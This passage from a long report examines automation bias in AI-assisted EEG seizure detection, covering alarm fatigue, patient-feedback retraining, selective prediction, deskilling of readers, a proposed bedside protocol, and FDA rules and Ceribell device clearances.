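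Reviewing only flagged segments also hides the seizures the software missed. If the morning reader examines the 44 alerts and confirms eight, the software's sensitivity will appear to be 100% in the hospital's own records.

A less restrictive design leaves the whole recording available but steers the reader's attention. Ceribell's software has an "Automated Insights Bar" that highlights regions for closer review. At Stanford it appeared in all the recordings with seizures, but its specificity was only 29% among recordings that already had a positive burden. That is consistent with the bar dismissing two of the seven false positives and highlighting the other five. It helped readers find where to look, but did little to separate real seizures from false ones. Readers lose nothing by having the bar if they also look between the highlighted regions, but someone with nine more patients to review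 may not do so.

### Trend displays for nurses and experts

Hospitals can save time without relying on software to identify seizures. A compressed spectral array turns hours of EEG into a single coloured picture, with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and colour showing the signal strength at each frequency. Many seizures appear as a solid flame shape. Akras and colleagues cite a sensitivity of up to 87.5% and a specificity of 92.5% for this sign.

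Results from another study they cite are less impressive:

| Method of review | Seizures found | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Colour display alone | 51–67% | 6 minutes |
| Colour display, then raw trace | 63–68% | 14.5 minutes |
| Raw trace alone | Not given in the review | 19 minutes |

Readers who used only the display saved 13 of the 19 minutes but missed at least a third of the seizures. Adding the raw trace raised the lower end of the range of detection rates but used up most of the time saved. In a separate study, reviewing 24 hours of recordings that contained seizures took 10 minutes with the display as a guide, compared with 44 minutes by the conventional method.

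The compression itself causes part of the loss. If a display fits four hours into 1,000 columns of pixels, each column covers about 14 seconds, and a one-minute seizure is about four columns wide. A seizure confined to a small area of the brain may also be hard to see when the display averages its signal with those of nearby channels.

Several studies have found that people without training in neurophysiology detect seizures on trend displays about as well as neurophysiologists. This is encouraging for hospitals that want nurses to screen recordings at night, but the scores may be similar partly because the display limits both groups. It removes the EEG waves, and a neurophysiologist's main advantage is the ability to read them. Akras and colleagues conclude that trend displays cannot fully replace review of the raw EEG.

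A trend display and an alarm pose different risks of over-reliance for nurses. The display doesn't interrupt anyone, so it causes no alarm fatigue, but somebody has to look at it. A seizure that begins just after an hourly check may go unseen for almost an hour. However, the nurse has to judge a pattern instead of accepting a percentage, and can notice that tonight's pattern differs from last night's even if no threshold has been crossed.

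### Alarms that staff stop answering

Intensive care nurses already answer alarms from heart monitors, ventilators and drug pumps. A seizure alert competes with these for their attention, and few nurses can check it by reading the EEG trace.

The EEG evidence is indirect. In the study by Frankel and colleagues, experts dismissed six correct markers among 99 false ones, but they were reviewing stored recordings, so this is distrust of a list rather than slowness to answer an alarm. In the ANSeR trial, staff recorded no seizure in four babies despite correct alarms, but they had heard few false ones. Neither study shows how nurses respond after dozens of alerts in one night.

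There is similar evidence from outside hospitals. In a May news release from the American Academy of Neurology (2026), the neurologist James Wheless said that some wearable seizure detectors have high false-alarm rates "that can discourage use and timely intervention". This is a clinician's judgement about families and caregivers, who can stop using a device. Nurses cannot remove a monitor that a doctor has ordered, so they are more likely to turn down the volume or leave the alert for later.

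Wheless was describing a test of EpiWatch, a smartwatch application that detects convulsive seizures. Brain & Life's *smartwatch app detects seizures* reports that the app detected 46 of 47 such seizures and gave 56 false alarms in more than 16,000 hours. That is about one every 286 hours, and at the same rate the ten-patient unit would probably have no false alarms overnight. The app missed one seizure because a caregiver was holding the patient's arm. But convulsions are much easier to detect than seizures with no outward sign, and a movement detector would be of little use to a comatose patient whose seizures do not cause shaking.

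Hospitals can reduce false EEG alerts by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more seizures. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a higher threshold cuts the night's false alerts from 36 to 12 and the detected seizures from eight to six. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 18% to a third. If staff answered half of the alerts at the old setting and 90% at the new one, they would respond to five or six seizures instead of four, even though the number of seizures that raised no alert had doubled from two to four. If staff had already been answering nearly every alert, the same change would lead them to respond to about two fewer seizures. The right threshold therefore depends on how staff respond to alerts, which accuracy studies do not measure.

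### Months of recording under the skin

Outside hospital, monitoring can last for months, and the longer it lasts, the more false detections there are. McWilliam and colleagues describe the REAL-ASE trial, in which 33 British adults with epilepsy are due to receive an implant under the scalp for six months of recording. The implant records two channels from three electrodes. An external unit clipped to the patient's clothes powers it and stores the data, which the patient uploads each day. Two of the researchers work for UNEEG, the company that makes the implant.

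The case for such a device is that patients' own seizure reports are unreliable. McWilliam and colleagues cite hospital studies in which patients failed to report 44–56% of the seizures that video-EEG captured. Patients may be asleep, not notice the seizure, or forget it afterwards. In an earlier study of 11 people with electrodes inside the skull, the average correlation between monthly diary counts and recorded seizures was only 0.30.

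No clinician could read six months of continuous EEG for 33 people, so software searches it first. In a test on nine people, the program had a mean sensitivity of 89% and made 5.5 false detections a day. That rate is slightly lower than the 0.3 an hour (about 7 a day) on the ten-patient unit, but over six months it adds up to about 1,000 false detections for each patient. To join the trial, participants need at least ten seizures a year in their diaries. Someone who recorded ten a year but had twice that many would have about ten seizures during the trial. The program would find about nine of them, and fewer than 1% of its detections would be correct.

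Experienced technicians will screen the recordings and remove suspected false positives before the treating clinician sees them. The clinician will receive marked-up data and a summary each week, and will discuss the findings with the patient at least monthly. This should protect clinicians from alarm fatigue, but it moves the tedious work to the technicians, who must pick out one real seizure from more than 100 detections. A technician who becomes too used to deleting false detections may delete a real seizure.

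Removing false positives does not recover seizures that the program missed. Clinicians will have access to the full recording at any time, but a busy neurologist is unlikely to search months of it, and McWilliam and colleagues point out that British neurologists do not routinely train in EEG. The harm is slower than in intensive care because nobody is waiting to stop a seizure that night, but an undercount could persuade a neurologist that a drug is working when it is not.

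The trial guards well against mistaking a clean list for an accurate one. A research team will review the raw EEG to count the seizures, then compare that count with the clinicians' counts and the patients' diaries. The main comparison uses correlation, which can hide a consistent undercount. If a patient has 10, 20 and 30 seizures in three consecutive months and the clinician counts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect although half the seizures are missing. The researchers also plan to calculate sensitivity and the average difference between counts, which would reveal the undercount.

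One planned measure is more doubtful. Clinicians will rate the algorithm's accuracy against their own quick review after technicians have removed many of its mistakes. A high rating could reflect the technicians' work and encourage a clinic to trust the software without them.

### Learning from the patient's answers

Patients can also help correct a detector directly. Goldblum, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, tested this with 13 adults undergoing video-EEG monitoring at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Eleven had electrodes on the scalp and two had them inside the skull. When software detected a possible seizure, a phone app asked the patient whether it was real, with yes, no or uncertain as possible answers. The interface's language model, GPT-4o-mini, handled only the conversation, and separate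 programs detected the seizures, although the NIH release describes the interface as "super intelligence".

Patients responded to 41 of 58 seizure alerts. They confirmed nine, rejected 22 and were uncertain about ten. The researchers used answers like these to retrain each patient's detector every three hours, whereas neurologists adjust implanted stimulators over months. According to the NIH release, retraining cut false alarms by about 80%. Goldblum and colleagues report median reductions of 78% with patients' presses of the ward's seizure button as labels and 73% with answers from the app. The app result came from only six patients and was not statistically significant.

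No patient experienced this improvement during the study because, for safety, the researchers kept the original detector running throughout each stay and tested the retrained versions afterwards on later parts of the recordings. This is a sensible way to test a new detector, but it cannot show whether patients or staff would have responded differently to fewer alarms.

Retraining did not improve sensitivity, which stayed close to the original detector's. On the ten-patient unit, an 80% cut would reduce the night's false alerts from 36 to about seven. Eight of 15 alerts would then be correct, or 53% instead of 18%, and staff would have much better reason to answer them. The detector would still miss the two silent seizures, and staff might even be less likely to find them, because a detector whose alarms are usually right may also seem more trustworthy when it is quiet.

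Patient feedback is a poor way to find those silent seizures. The app asked only about events that the software had already detected with high confidence, and it sent no alerts between 9pm and 8am. Some patients could not remember a seizure afterwards, and others would not have felt it. In the six patients with usable answers, the median share of true seizures confirmed through the app was 0%. The median for the seizure button was 100%, but only about half of the presses marked a true seizure.

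The labels could also train the detector to treat real seizures as normal activity. The researchers left unanswered detections out of the training data, but they labelled the rest of the recording as non-seizure unless the patient had confirmed a seizure there. This mislabelled seizures that neither the software nor the patient noticed, as well as real seizures that a patient with no memory of them rejected as false alarms. Over a few days, this did not measurably reduce sensitivity. Over months at home, repeated mislabelling could make the detector less likely to flag the seizures that the patient cannot report. A comatose patient in intensive care could not give feedback at all.

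According to the NIH release, expert feedback reduced false alarms by only another 2%. An awake patient can often tell that an alarm was false, so this is where the patient's knowledge is most useful and the expert's is least needed. An expert's advantage is in recognising seizures that the patient did not notice. A count of false alarms does not measure this, so the 2% figure understates the value of expert feedback.

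The way the system chose segments for expert review also limited this advantage. At the end of each day, it selected the ten 90-second segments that the detector had classified with the least confidence for a clinician to label. These added up to 15 minutes, or about 1% of the recording. This method settles borderline cases efficiently, but it would not select a seizure that the detector had classified as normal with high confidence.

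## Design and training that keep expert review independent

An expert adds most to a detector by catching the seizures it misses, and even a reader who misses more seizures than the detector can do this. On the 604 recordings that experts and Clarity both assessed, the typical reader missed 40% of status epilepticus cases and Clarity missed 12.5%. If their mistakes are independent and either can raise the alarm, only 5% of cases (0.40 × 0.125) go unnoticed. A reader who simply accepts the display misses the same 12.5% that Clarity does.

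### Shared blind spots and extra false alarms

The 5% figure assumes that the seizures the software misses are no harder for people to detect than other seizures. If the software misses a share *m* of seizures and the reader misses a share *k* of those, together they miss *m* × *k*. With *k* at 40%, they miss 5%. If faint or unusual seizures are hard for both to detect and *k* is 80%, they miss 10%, and most of the benefit is lost even though the reader never deferred to the software.

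This happened in a Danish trial of software that listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025), the dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer. The dispatchers could therefore add little to the software. The alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, and dispatchers seem to have ignored many of the correct ones.

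Letting either the software or the reader raise the alarm also adds their false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, ten of them in status epilepticus, the software alone would give about 60 false alarms and the typical reader alone about 13, based on their specificities in the same recordings (93.9% and 98.7%). If either can raise the alarm, there would be about 72. Requiring both to agree would give less than one false alarm but miss nearly half of the true cases. A hospital can reasonably let either one flag a patient for a second look, but require both to agree before an anaesthetic coma.

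### Reading the trace first

The simplest way to protect independence is to have the expert read the trace before seeing the software's output. The expert then has an opinion to compare with the output, and the hospital has a record of that unaided reading.

Answering first does not stop people from changing their minds. The physicians who consulted CORA about dermatology had all answered before seeing its advice, but they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. In Everett's trial, clinicians did about equally well whether the system gave its opinion before or after theirs. The order probably matters less than what the hospital does with the first answer. If the hospital automatically sends a recording to another reader whenever the expert's first reading disagrees with the software, the expert cannot cancel that check by deferring later. The seizure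 experiments did not test such a rule.

EEG readers already have a similar rule for the patient's history. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society recommends describing a routine EEG objectively, then interpreting it in relation to the reason for the test. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows why, because experts called more EEGs abnormal when they reread them with a history suggestive of epilepsy. Changes towards abnormal outnumbered changes towards normal by 21 among 168 responses. Ordinary inconsistency should produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, so the history probably changed about 21 responses, or one in eight. A general drift towards abnormal on second readings is unlikely to explain this, because there was no such drift among patients whose history made epilepsy unlikely.

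Many readers do not follow the recommendation. Nascimento, Jing and colleagues surveyed 389 EEG readers in 60 countries for *EEG reading with or without clinical information* (2022). Among the 167 epileptologists, 62% looked at the history or brain scans before describing the trace, but 46 of those 104 had already finished analysing it. The other 58, about a third of all the epileptologists, saw the history before or during the analysis, as did half of the general neurologists without fellowship training. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and email, so these shares may not hold elsewhere.

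According to Nascimento and colleagues, a patient's history can make a reader search too hard and notice things that are not there, or it can influence how the reader classifies something that is. A red display could have both effects, and a green one could shorten the search. The survey also suggests that a rule relying on self-discipline will not work. EEG viewing software could instead hide the burden trend until the reader has saved a description, which would add a few minutes per recording.

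Even when the trend is hidden, a neurologist whose phone rings at 3am can guess that there has been an alert. A hospital could weaken that clue by also sending some recordings that triggered no alert and by wording every request for a reading the same way.

### Showing how sure the software is

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some make people weigh the evidence themselves, for example by having them read the EEG before seeing the system's output. Others help people judge how reliable the system is, by explaining its output or showing how certain it is.

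A burden of 50% on Clarity's display does not mean an even chance of a seizure, although the percentage looks like a measure of certainty. A patient with continuous borderline discharges can have a burden of 100% even though most experts would see no seizure. Kamousi and colleagues considered their program reliable at the extremes, for possible status epilepticus and for plainly slow or normal activity, but considerably less reliable for brief or infrequent abnormalities. Designers could put this in words on the display, for example by labelling the middle range "uncertain: needs an expert".

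There is little evidence that showing a probability would help. The ANSeR detector for newborns and the score that Kerr and colleagues tested both showed one, but neither study compared the display with one that omitted it. A probability is also of little use to a nurse unless the protocol specifies what to do in response.

### Withholding uncertain advice

Selective prediction is a stricter remedy, in which the software hides its output when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually test it by simulation, assuming that clinicians who know the output has been hidden will decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

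The clinicians reviewed written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a program that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. Three of those six cases included at least one score the researchers had identified as misleading.

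The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of misleading scores. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. They also hid some correct scores, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate an imperfect mechanism.

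The results below cover only the conditions with misleading scores.

| | No software | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding reduced the overall harm because it removed the extra unneeded treatments. It did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians failed to treat 31 of every 100 patients who needed treatment when they worked alone, and 42 of every 100 when the program abstained.

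Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the program's abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, despite having confirmed that an abstention did not mean this. The scores still visible may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Participants who had used decision-support tools before missed only 2 points more than without software, while those who had not missed 13 points more. People may learn from experience what an abstention means, but the researchers did not test the difference statistically, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

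The comparison between showing and withholding scores was randomised, so it is fairly strong. The comparison with no software is weaker, because everyone did the unaided cases first and fatigue could have affected the later ones. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, although the rise in missed treatments was significant.

A seizure monitor is used to answer one question instead of three, so the second explanation may not apply to it. The first is a serious concern, because at night a blank display without an alarm looks much like a green one. A monitor that abstains should therefore give staff a task, such as getting the trace read within 30 minutes, and its screen should never suggest that all is well.

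The experiment also had known correct answers, which a detector in clinical use lacks. At Kent Hospital, Clarity displayed a seizure burden of 0% through repeated seizures, and it is hard to see what would have made it abstain. A detector could hide burdens in the unreliable middle range, but brief and scattered seizures often fall there, so staff would lose the only clue to some real seizures.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

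The experiments give little evidence that explanations help clinicians spot faulty reasoning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Only the first difference was statistically significant, but the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ reliably between correct and incorrect advice. The explanations may simply have made people somewhat more willing to agree with the advice, whether or not it was correct.

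*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues that included explanations written by a language model. Lay participants showed more automation bias with these explanations, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

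The trial of CORA shows how a useful explanation can still mislead. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA answered 93% of questions correctly when most raters thought at least one of its citations supported the answer, and 66% when they did not, so trusting a well-supported answer was sensible on average. Physicians adopted correct advice more than twice as often when they saw support for it (77% versus 34%). But they also saw support in most of the cases where they replaced a correct answer with CORA's wrong one.

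Some explanations also describe the program poorly. Sánchez points out that many systems compute an approximate explanation after the prediction, and that different methods can contradict each other. In an example from Hildt, one explanation method highlighted partly different brain regions for each of three networks that classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease.

Explanations may be better at correcting under-reliance. Hildt suggests that the emergency dispatchers ignored correct alerts partly because they could not tell why the software had raised them, though nobody has studied their reasons. In seizure monitoring, the most useful explanation is probably one the user can check, such as a mark on the ten seconds of trace that set off the alert. An epileptologist can judge those ten seconds almost at once, but a nurse who cannot read EEG cannot use the mark to check the alert and may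 only become more confident in it.

ProtoPMed-EEG, which shows a similar stored example beside each new sample, comes close to this design. Lab Manager reports that the eight people who used it did better than people in an earlier study who used a comparable program without explanations. That is encouraging, but a comparison between separate studies cannot isolate the effect of the examples.

### Sampling the quiet stretches

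An expert also has to read some stretches of the recording that the software did not flag, because these remedies don't help find seizures in parts that nobody opens.

The ten-patient unit from the earlier example had 76 hours without an alert in one night, two of which contained a missed seizure. If an expert read eight of those hours, chosen at random, the review would take about 13 minutes at the usual reading speed. It would have a 20% chance of including at least one of the missed seizures, which is poor protection for that night's patients.

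The sample is much better for measuring the detector. Over 30 such nights, the software would detect about 240 seizures and miss about 60. The expert would find about six of the 60 and, knowing that the sample covered roughly a tenth of the quiet hours, could estimate the total missed, which gives a sensitivity of about 80%. Chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 66% to 92%, and the range would be wider if the missed seizures cluster in a few patients. Still, a hospital that reviewed only flagged stretches would find none of the missed seizures and would record a sensitivity of 100%.

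Sampling can also make expert review more independent. If the reading list mixes flagged and unflagged stretches of the recording without labels, the reader cannot tell which ones the software flagged. This benefit is inferred from how automation bias works, and the monitoring studies did not test it. A hospital that wants to protect individual patients should add targeted readings, for example of anyone who remains unresponsive while the display is green.

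### Local errors and new versions

Clinicians need to know how a detector performs on their own patients to judge how far to trust it, and they rarely learn this by using it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later check on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

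A seizure service could log every disagreement between the software and the final expert reading, and tell the night staff how each alert turned out. Kerr and colleagues showed that such feedback is possible in an experiment, where readers learned the true diagnosis after each case, but did not test whether it improved their judgement. Sánchez proposes disagreement rates as a safety indicator but says they still need prospective testing.

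Most hospitals see too few cases of status epilepticus to learn much alone about the ones a detector misses. The community hospital that Shivamurthy and colleagues studied had one case in three months. At that rate, a detector that misses one case in eight would miss about one every two years, and Ceribell would have retrained the program about four times by then. Hospitals would have to pool their results and record the software version for each one. They could also keep a set of recordings, including past misses, that they never release for training, and run each new version on it before staff use it. This would require the manufacturer's cooperation because its server does the analysis.

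False alarms are common enough that a hospital can measure their rate within weeks. If a new version of the monitoring software doubles that rate, the unit should find out before its nurses start ignoring the alarms.

### Keeping the readers skilled

Independent review is worth less if the reviewers lose their skill. If the typical reader's miss rate rose from 40% to 80%, the share of cases that an independent reader and the software both miss would double from 5% to 10%. *Ontological deskilling* describes how this could happen. People who hand a task to software get fewer chances to practise it, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they know.

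The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced detection software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

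Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

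A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
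|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the software. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between procedures with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone, but that would not help a hospital that intends to keep it. The Norwegian result also does not rule out real harm, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

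Neither number should be applied to EEG reading, which is a different skill that doctors start with much less training in. In *The future of EEG education in the era of artificial intelligence*, McLaren, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute many neurology graduates' low confidence in reading EEGs to poor teaching, limited exposure and a lack of objective standards. These doctors are more at risk of never acquiring the skill than of losing it to software. McLaren and colleagues note that inexperienced ECG readers may lack the confidence to override the computer, and argue that hospitals will keep needing well-trained readers who can. Better readers would also produce better labels for training future programs.

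They want trainees to learn where each program applies and where it fails. For example, a program built for intensive care EEG should not be used on outpatient recordings, and many types of seizure have no dedicated detector. They also suggest that trainees could spend less time scrolling through multiday recordings and concentrate on the snippets that software flags. This would save many hours but conflicts with their main aim, because someone who sees only flagged snippets gets no practice searching a long trace and never sees what the software left out. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European transplant society, recommends periodic practice with the AI switched off. For EEG trainees, that could mean reading some whole recordings unaided each month and comparing the results with an expert's.

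Advocates reply that AI can train readers as well as replace their practice. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion article, makes this case for medicine generally but acknowledges the concern that early-career doctors may not acquire essential skills. The idea is plausible for EEG because software can supply thousands of labelled examples, including rare patterns that a trainee might otherwise wait years to see, and give immediate answers. McLaren and colleagues add that work with a neural network has already suggested new EEG features for predicting patients' outcomes, which people could learn to recognise.

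The Norwegian trial gives reason not to assume that this happens by itself. Its inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but once it was removed, their results did not differ significantly from their starting results after the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients. That software was built to point out polyps, not to teach. A teaching program would have trainees answer first, then show them the expert consensus, and later test them without help. That unaided test, rather than trainees' results with the program running, would show whether the teaching had worked.

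### A protocol for one patient

The case of the 70-year-old man who has not woken since his convulsion can show how these measures fit together. A nurse has fitted the headband, and a neurologist is on call at home.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The emergency doctor examines him and writes down how likely a seizure seems before looking at the display. | Inference. People who answer first still give up some right answers. |
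| At a 90% alert, the doctor checks the electrodes and calls the neurologist. One dose of a benzodiazepine may be reasonable on clinical grounds. | Clinical advice from Luo and colleagues. No randomised trial. |
| The neurologist reads the trace with the burden hidden, knowing only the man's age and sex, and saves a description. | Evidence from Yuan and colleagues that context shifts experts' readings. That hiding software output helps in the same way is inference. |
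| The neurologist then looks at the notes, the drugs already given and the software's output, and advises on treatment. Both answers stay on record. | Inference. |
| Nobody starts an anaesthetic coma until an expert has confirmed the seizure on the trace. | Evidence from a simulation on the 604 recordings, in which expert confirmation reduced false alarms without lowering the experts' sensitivity. |
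| If the neurologist and the software disagree, a second expert reads the trace. | Inference from the independence calculation, which shared blind spots would weaken. |
| If the software cannot classify the signal, the screen says so and staff have 30 minutes to get the trace read. | Evidence from Jabbour and colleagues that abstaining raises missed cases. That a deadline prevents this is inference. |
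| If the display stays green but he does not wake, the neurologist reads the trace anyway and repeats this during the night. | Evidence from Kent Hospital and from mammography that a lack of warning can hide real disease. The timing is inference. |
| In the morning, an expert reviews the flagged stretches and a random sample of the rest, and tells the night doctor the result. | Inference. |

The main demand is on the neurologist's time at night. If the hospital has to ration it, EEG readings before an anaesthetic coma should come first, followed by readings for patients whose display is green but who do not wake. The second expert can wait until morning unless the disagreement would change treatment sooner. If no neurologist answers, the doctor may still give the single dose on clinical grounds, but should arrange a transfer to a hospital where someone can read the EEG instead of relying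 on the display to decide whether the man needs a coma.

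## How regulators and professional bodies separate support from replacement

Adopting a protocol like the one for the 70-year-old man is largely a hospital's choice. Regulators deal mostly with the software's maker and decide what it may sell and claim. They write a good deal about support and independent review, but seldom about who must read an EEG or how soon.

### The American test for exempt software

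In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
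2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

A seizure detector fails the first criterion because it analyses a signal. The FDA gives the example of software that searches an ECG waveform for an abnormal rhythm, which it counts as a device. EEG is not among the examples, but it is plainly the same kind of data. Failing one criterion is enough to make the detector a regulated device, even if the company sells it purely as support.

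The raw trace does not count as medical information under the second criterion either. The FDA uses that term for information such as a single blood result or a doctor's written report. A program that took a neurologist's report of status epilepticus and listed the treatments from a guideline could meet this criterion, because a person would already have interpreted the signal.

Under the third criterion, software may offer options but may not issue a specific diagnosis or directive. The FDA gives the example of a program that searches a patient's information for signs of stroke or sepsis and sounds an alarm. That program is a device even if it doesn't process a signal. An alert for possible status epilepticus has much the same function.

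A seizure detector fails the fourth criterion because its alerts require urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The professional must also be able to understand that basis, so a nurse who cannot read an EEG could not properly review a seizure alert even with enough time.

Programs that work from a patient's history are closer to being exempt. The score that Kerr and colleagues tested and the EpiScreen language model use no EEG signal, and doctors seldom have to distinguish epileptic from functional seizures within minutes. Such a program might be exempt if it explained the basis for its output well enough. The FDA would then not check its accuracy before sale, on the assumption that clinicians would review that basis themselves. That assumption is open to doubt, because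 the average readers in Kerr's study seem to have followed wrong scores almost as readily as right ones.

The test therefore determines which software the FDA regulates, not whether that software supports or replaces a clinician, since many regulated devices only provide support. One has to read a detector's clearance to find out how much of the decision may be left to it.

### The FDA on automation bias

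The FDA defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated suggestion and recognises errors of both commission and omission. It says urgency makes the bias worse because users lack time to consider other information, but time pressure had mixed effects in the experiments.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004, before smartphones were common. The article's age is a weak objection, since many later medical experiments have found the same bias. The FDA's conclusion also does not depend on haste making people more deferential, because a doctor with no time to check an alert cannot catch its mistakes, however sceptical they are.

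In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias and time-critical decisions under the third criterion, on recommendations. It has since moved its discussion of automation bias, and most of its reasoning about urgency, to the fourth criterion, on independent review. The FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives only one recommendation. Such software could not be exempt in 2022, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

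Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged and that the agency still has not defined "time critical". The guidance gives a hint in one example, where software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a cardiovascular event may escape enforcement, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours may not.

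The FDA first published this revision on January 6 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review noticed that it still contained a statement excluding time-critical software under the third criterion, possibly by oversight. The current version, dated January 29, corrects this, although several of its examples of urgent software still cite the third and fourth criteria together. The revisions do not affect seizure detectors, because analysing the EEG is enough to make them devices.

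### Two clearances, two different claims

Ceribell holds separate clearances for a monitor that looks only for status epilepticus and for its general seizure detector.

| | Status Epilepticus Monitor, 2023 | Seizure Detection Software, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults at risk of seizures | Anyone aged 1 or over |
| Users | Qualified healthcare professionals | Qualified clinical practitioners |
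| Output | Status detected or not detected | Marked stretches of EEG, and notifications at three levels of seizure burden |
| Claim about status epilepticus | Diagnoses electrographic status epilepticus | Gives no diagnostic conclusion |
| Role of the expert | Still needed for every other abnormal pattern | Notifications cannot replace real-time monitoring by an expert |

Neither clearance restricts use to people who can read an EEG or requires an expert's reading before treatment. In the 2023 clearance, the FDA accepted that the monitor does not substitute for a clinician's review "with respect to any other types" of abnormal pattern, which implies that it may replace that review for status epilepticus. The clinician still decides on treatment and is supposed to use the diagnosis as one input among several.

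The monitor detects seizures in the same way as the company's earlier product, then checks whether they amount to status epilepticus. The earlier product's label, like the 2025 label, ruled out any diagnostic conclusion. Much the same analysis of the same signal can therefore carry the word "diagnosis" or a disclaimer, depending on what the company applied for and what evidence it submitted.

According to 24x7's *Ceribell ClarityPro Receives FDA Clearance*, Ceribell markets the monitor as ClarityPro and presented it as the only device with an FDA indication for diagnosing electrographic status epilepticus in adults. Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people, granted hospitals an extra payment of up to $913.90 per eligible patient. This gave hospitals a financial reason to prefer the product with the stronger diagnostic claim.

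Kamousi and colleagues, several of them company employees, were more modest about the technology. AJMC's *Ceribell's Status Epilepticus Software Receives FDA Clearance With CMS NTAP Coverage Included* quotes their statement that machine learning "will never replace a careful history and examination". This supports keeping a clinician at the bedside but leaves open whether an expert must also read the trace.

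The 2025 clearance extended the general detector from adults to children. In the data that Ceribell gave the FDA, the 90% threshold produced a false notification about once every 40 hours in adults and once every 12 hours in children aged 1 to 11. A unit monitoring ten patients would therefore get a false notification about every four hours if they were adults and every 70 minutes if they were young children. Both rates were well within the FDA's limit, but nurses on a children's ward would have more reason to ignore the alarm. In November 2025 the FDA also cleared a version for infants.

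Ceribell may update the 2025 software without a new application if it follows a plan the FDA approved in advance. It must test each version on independent recordings against the same limits and tell customers about the change. This gets improvements to patients sooner, but the FDA will not necessarily have examined a new version before staff rely on it.

### "No worse off"

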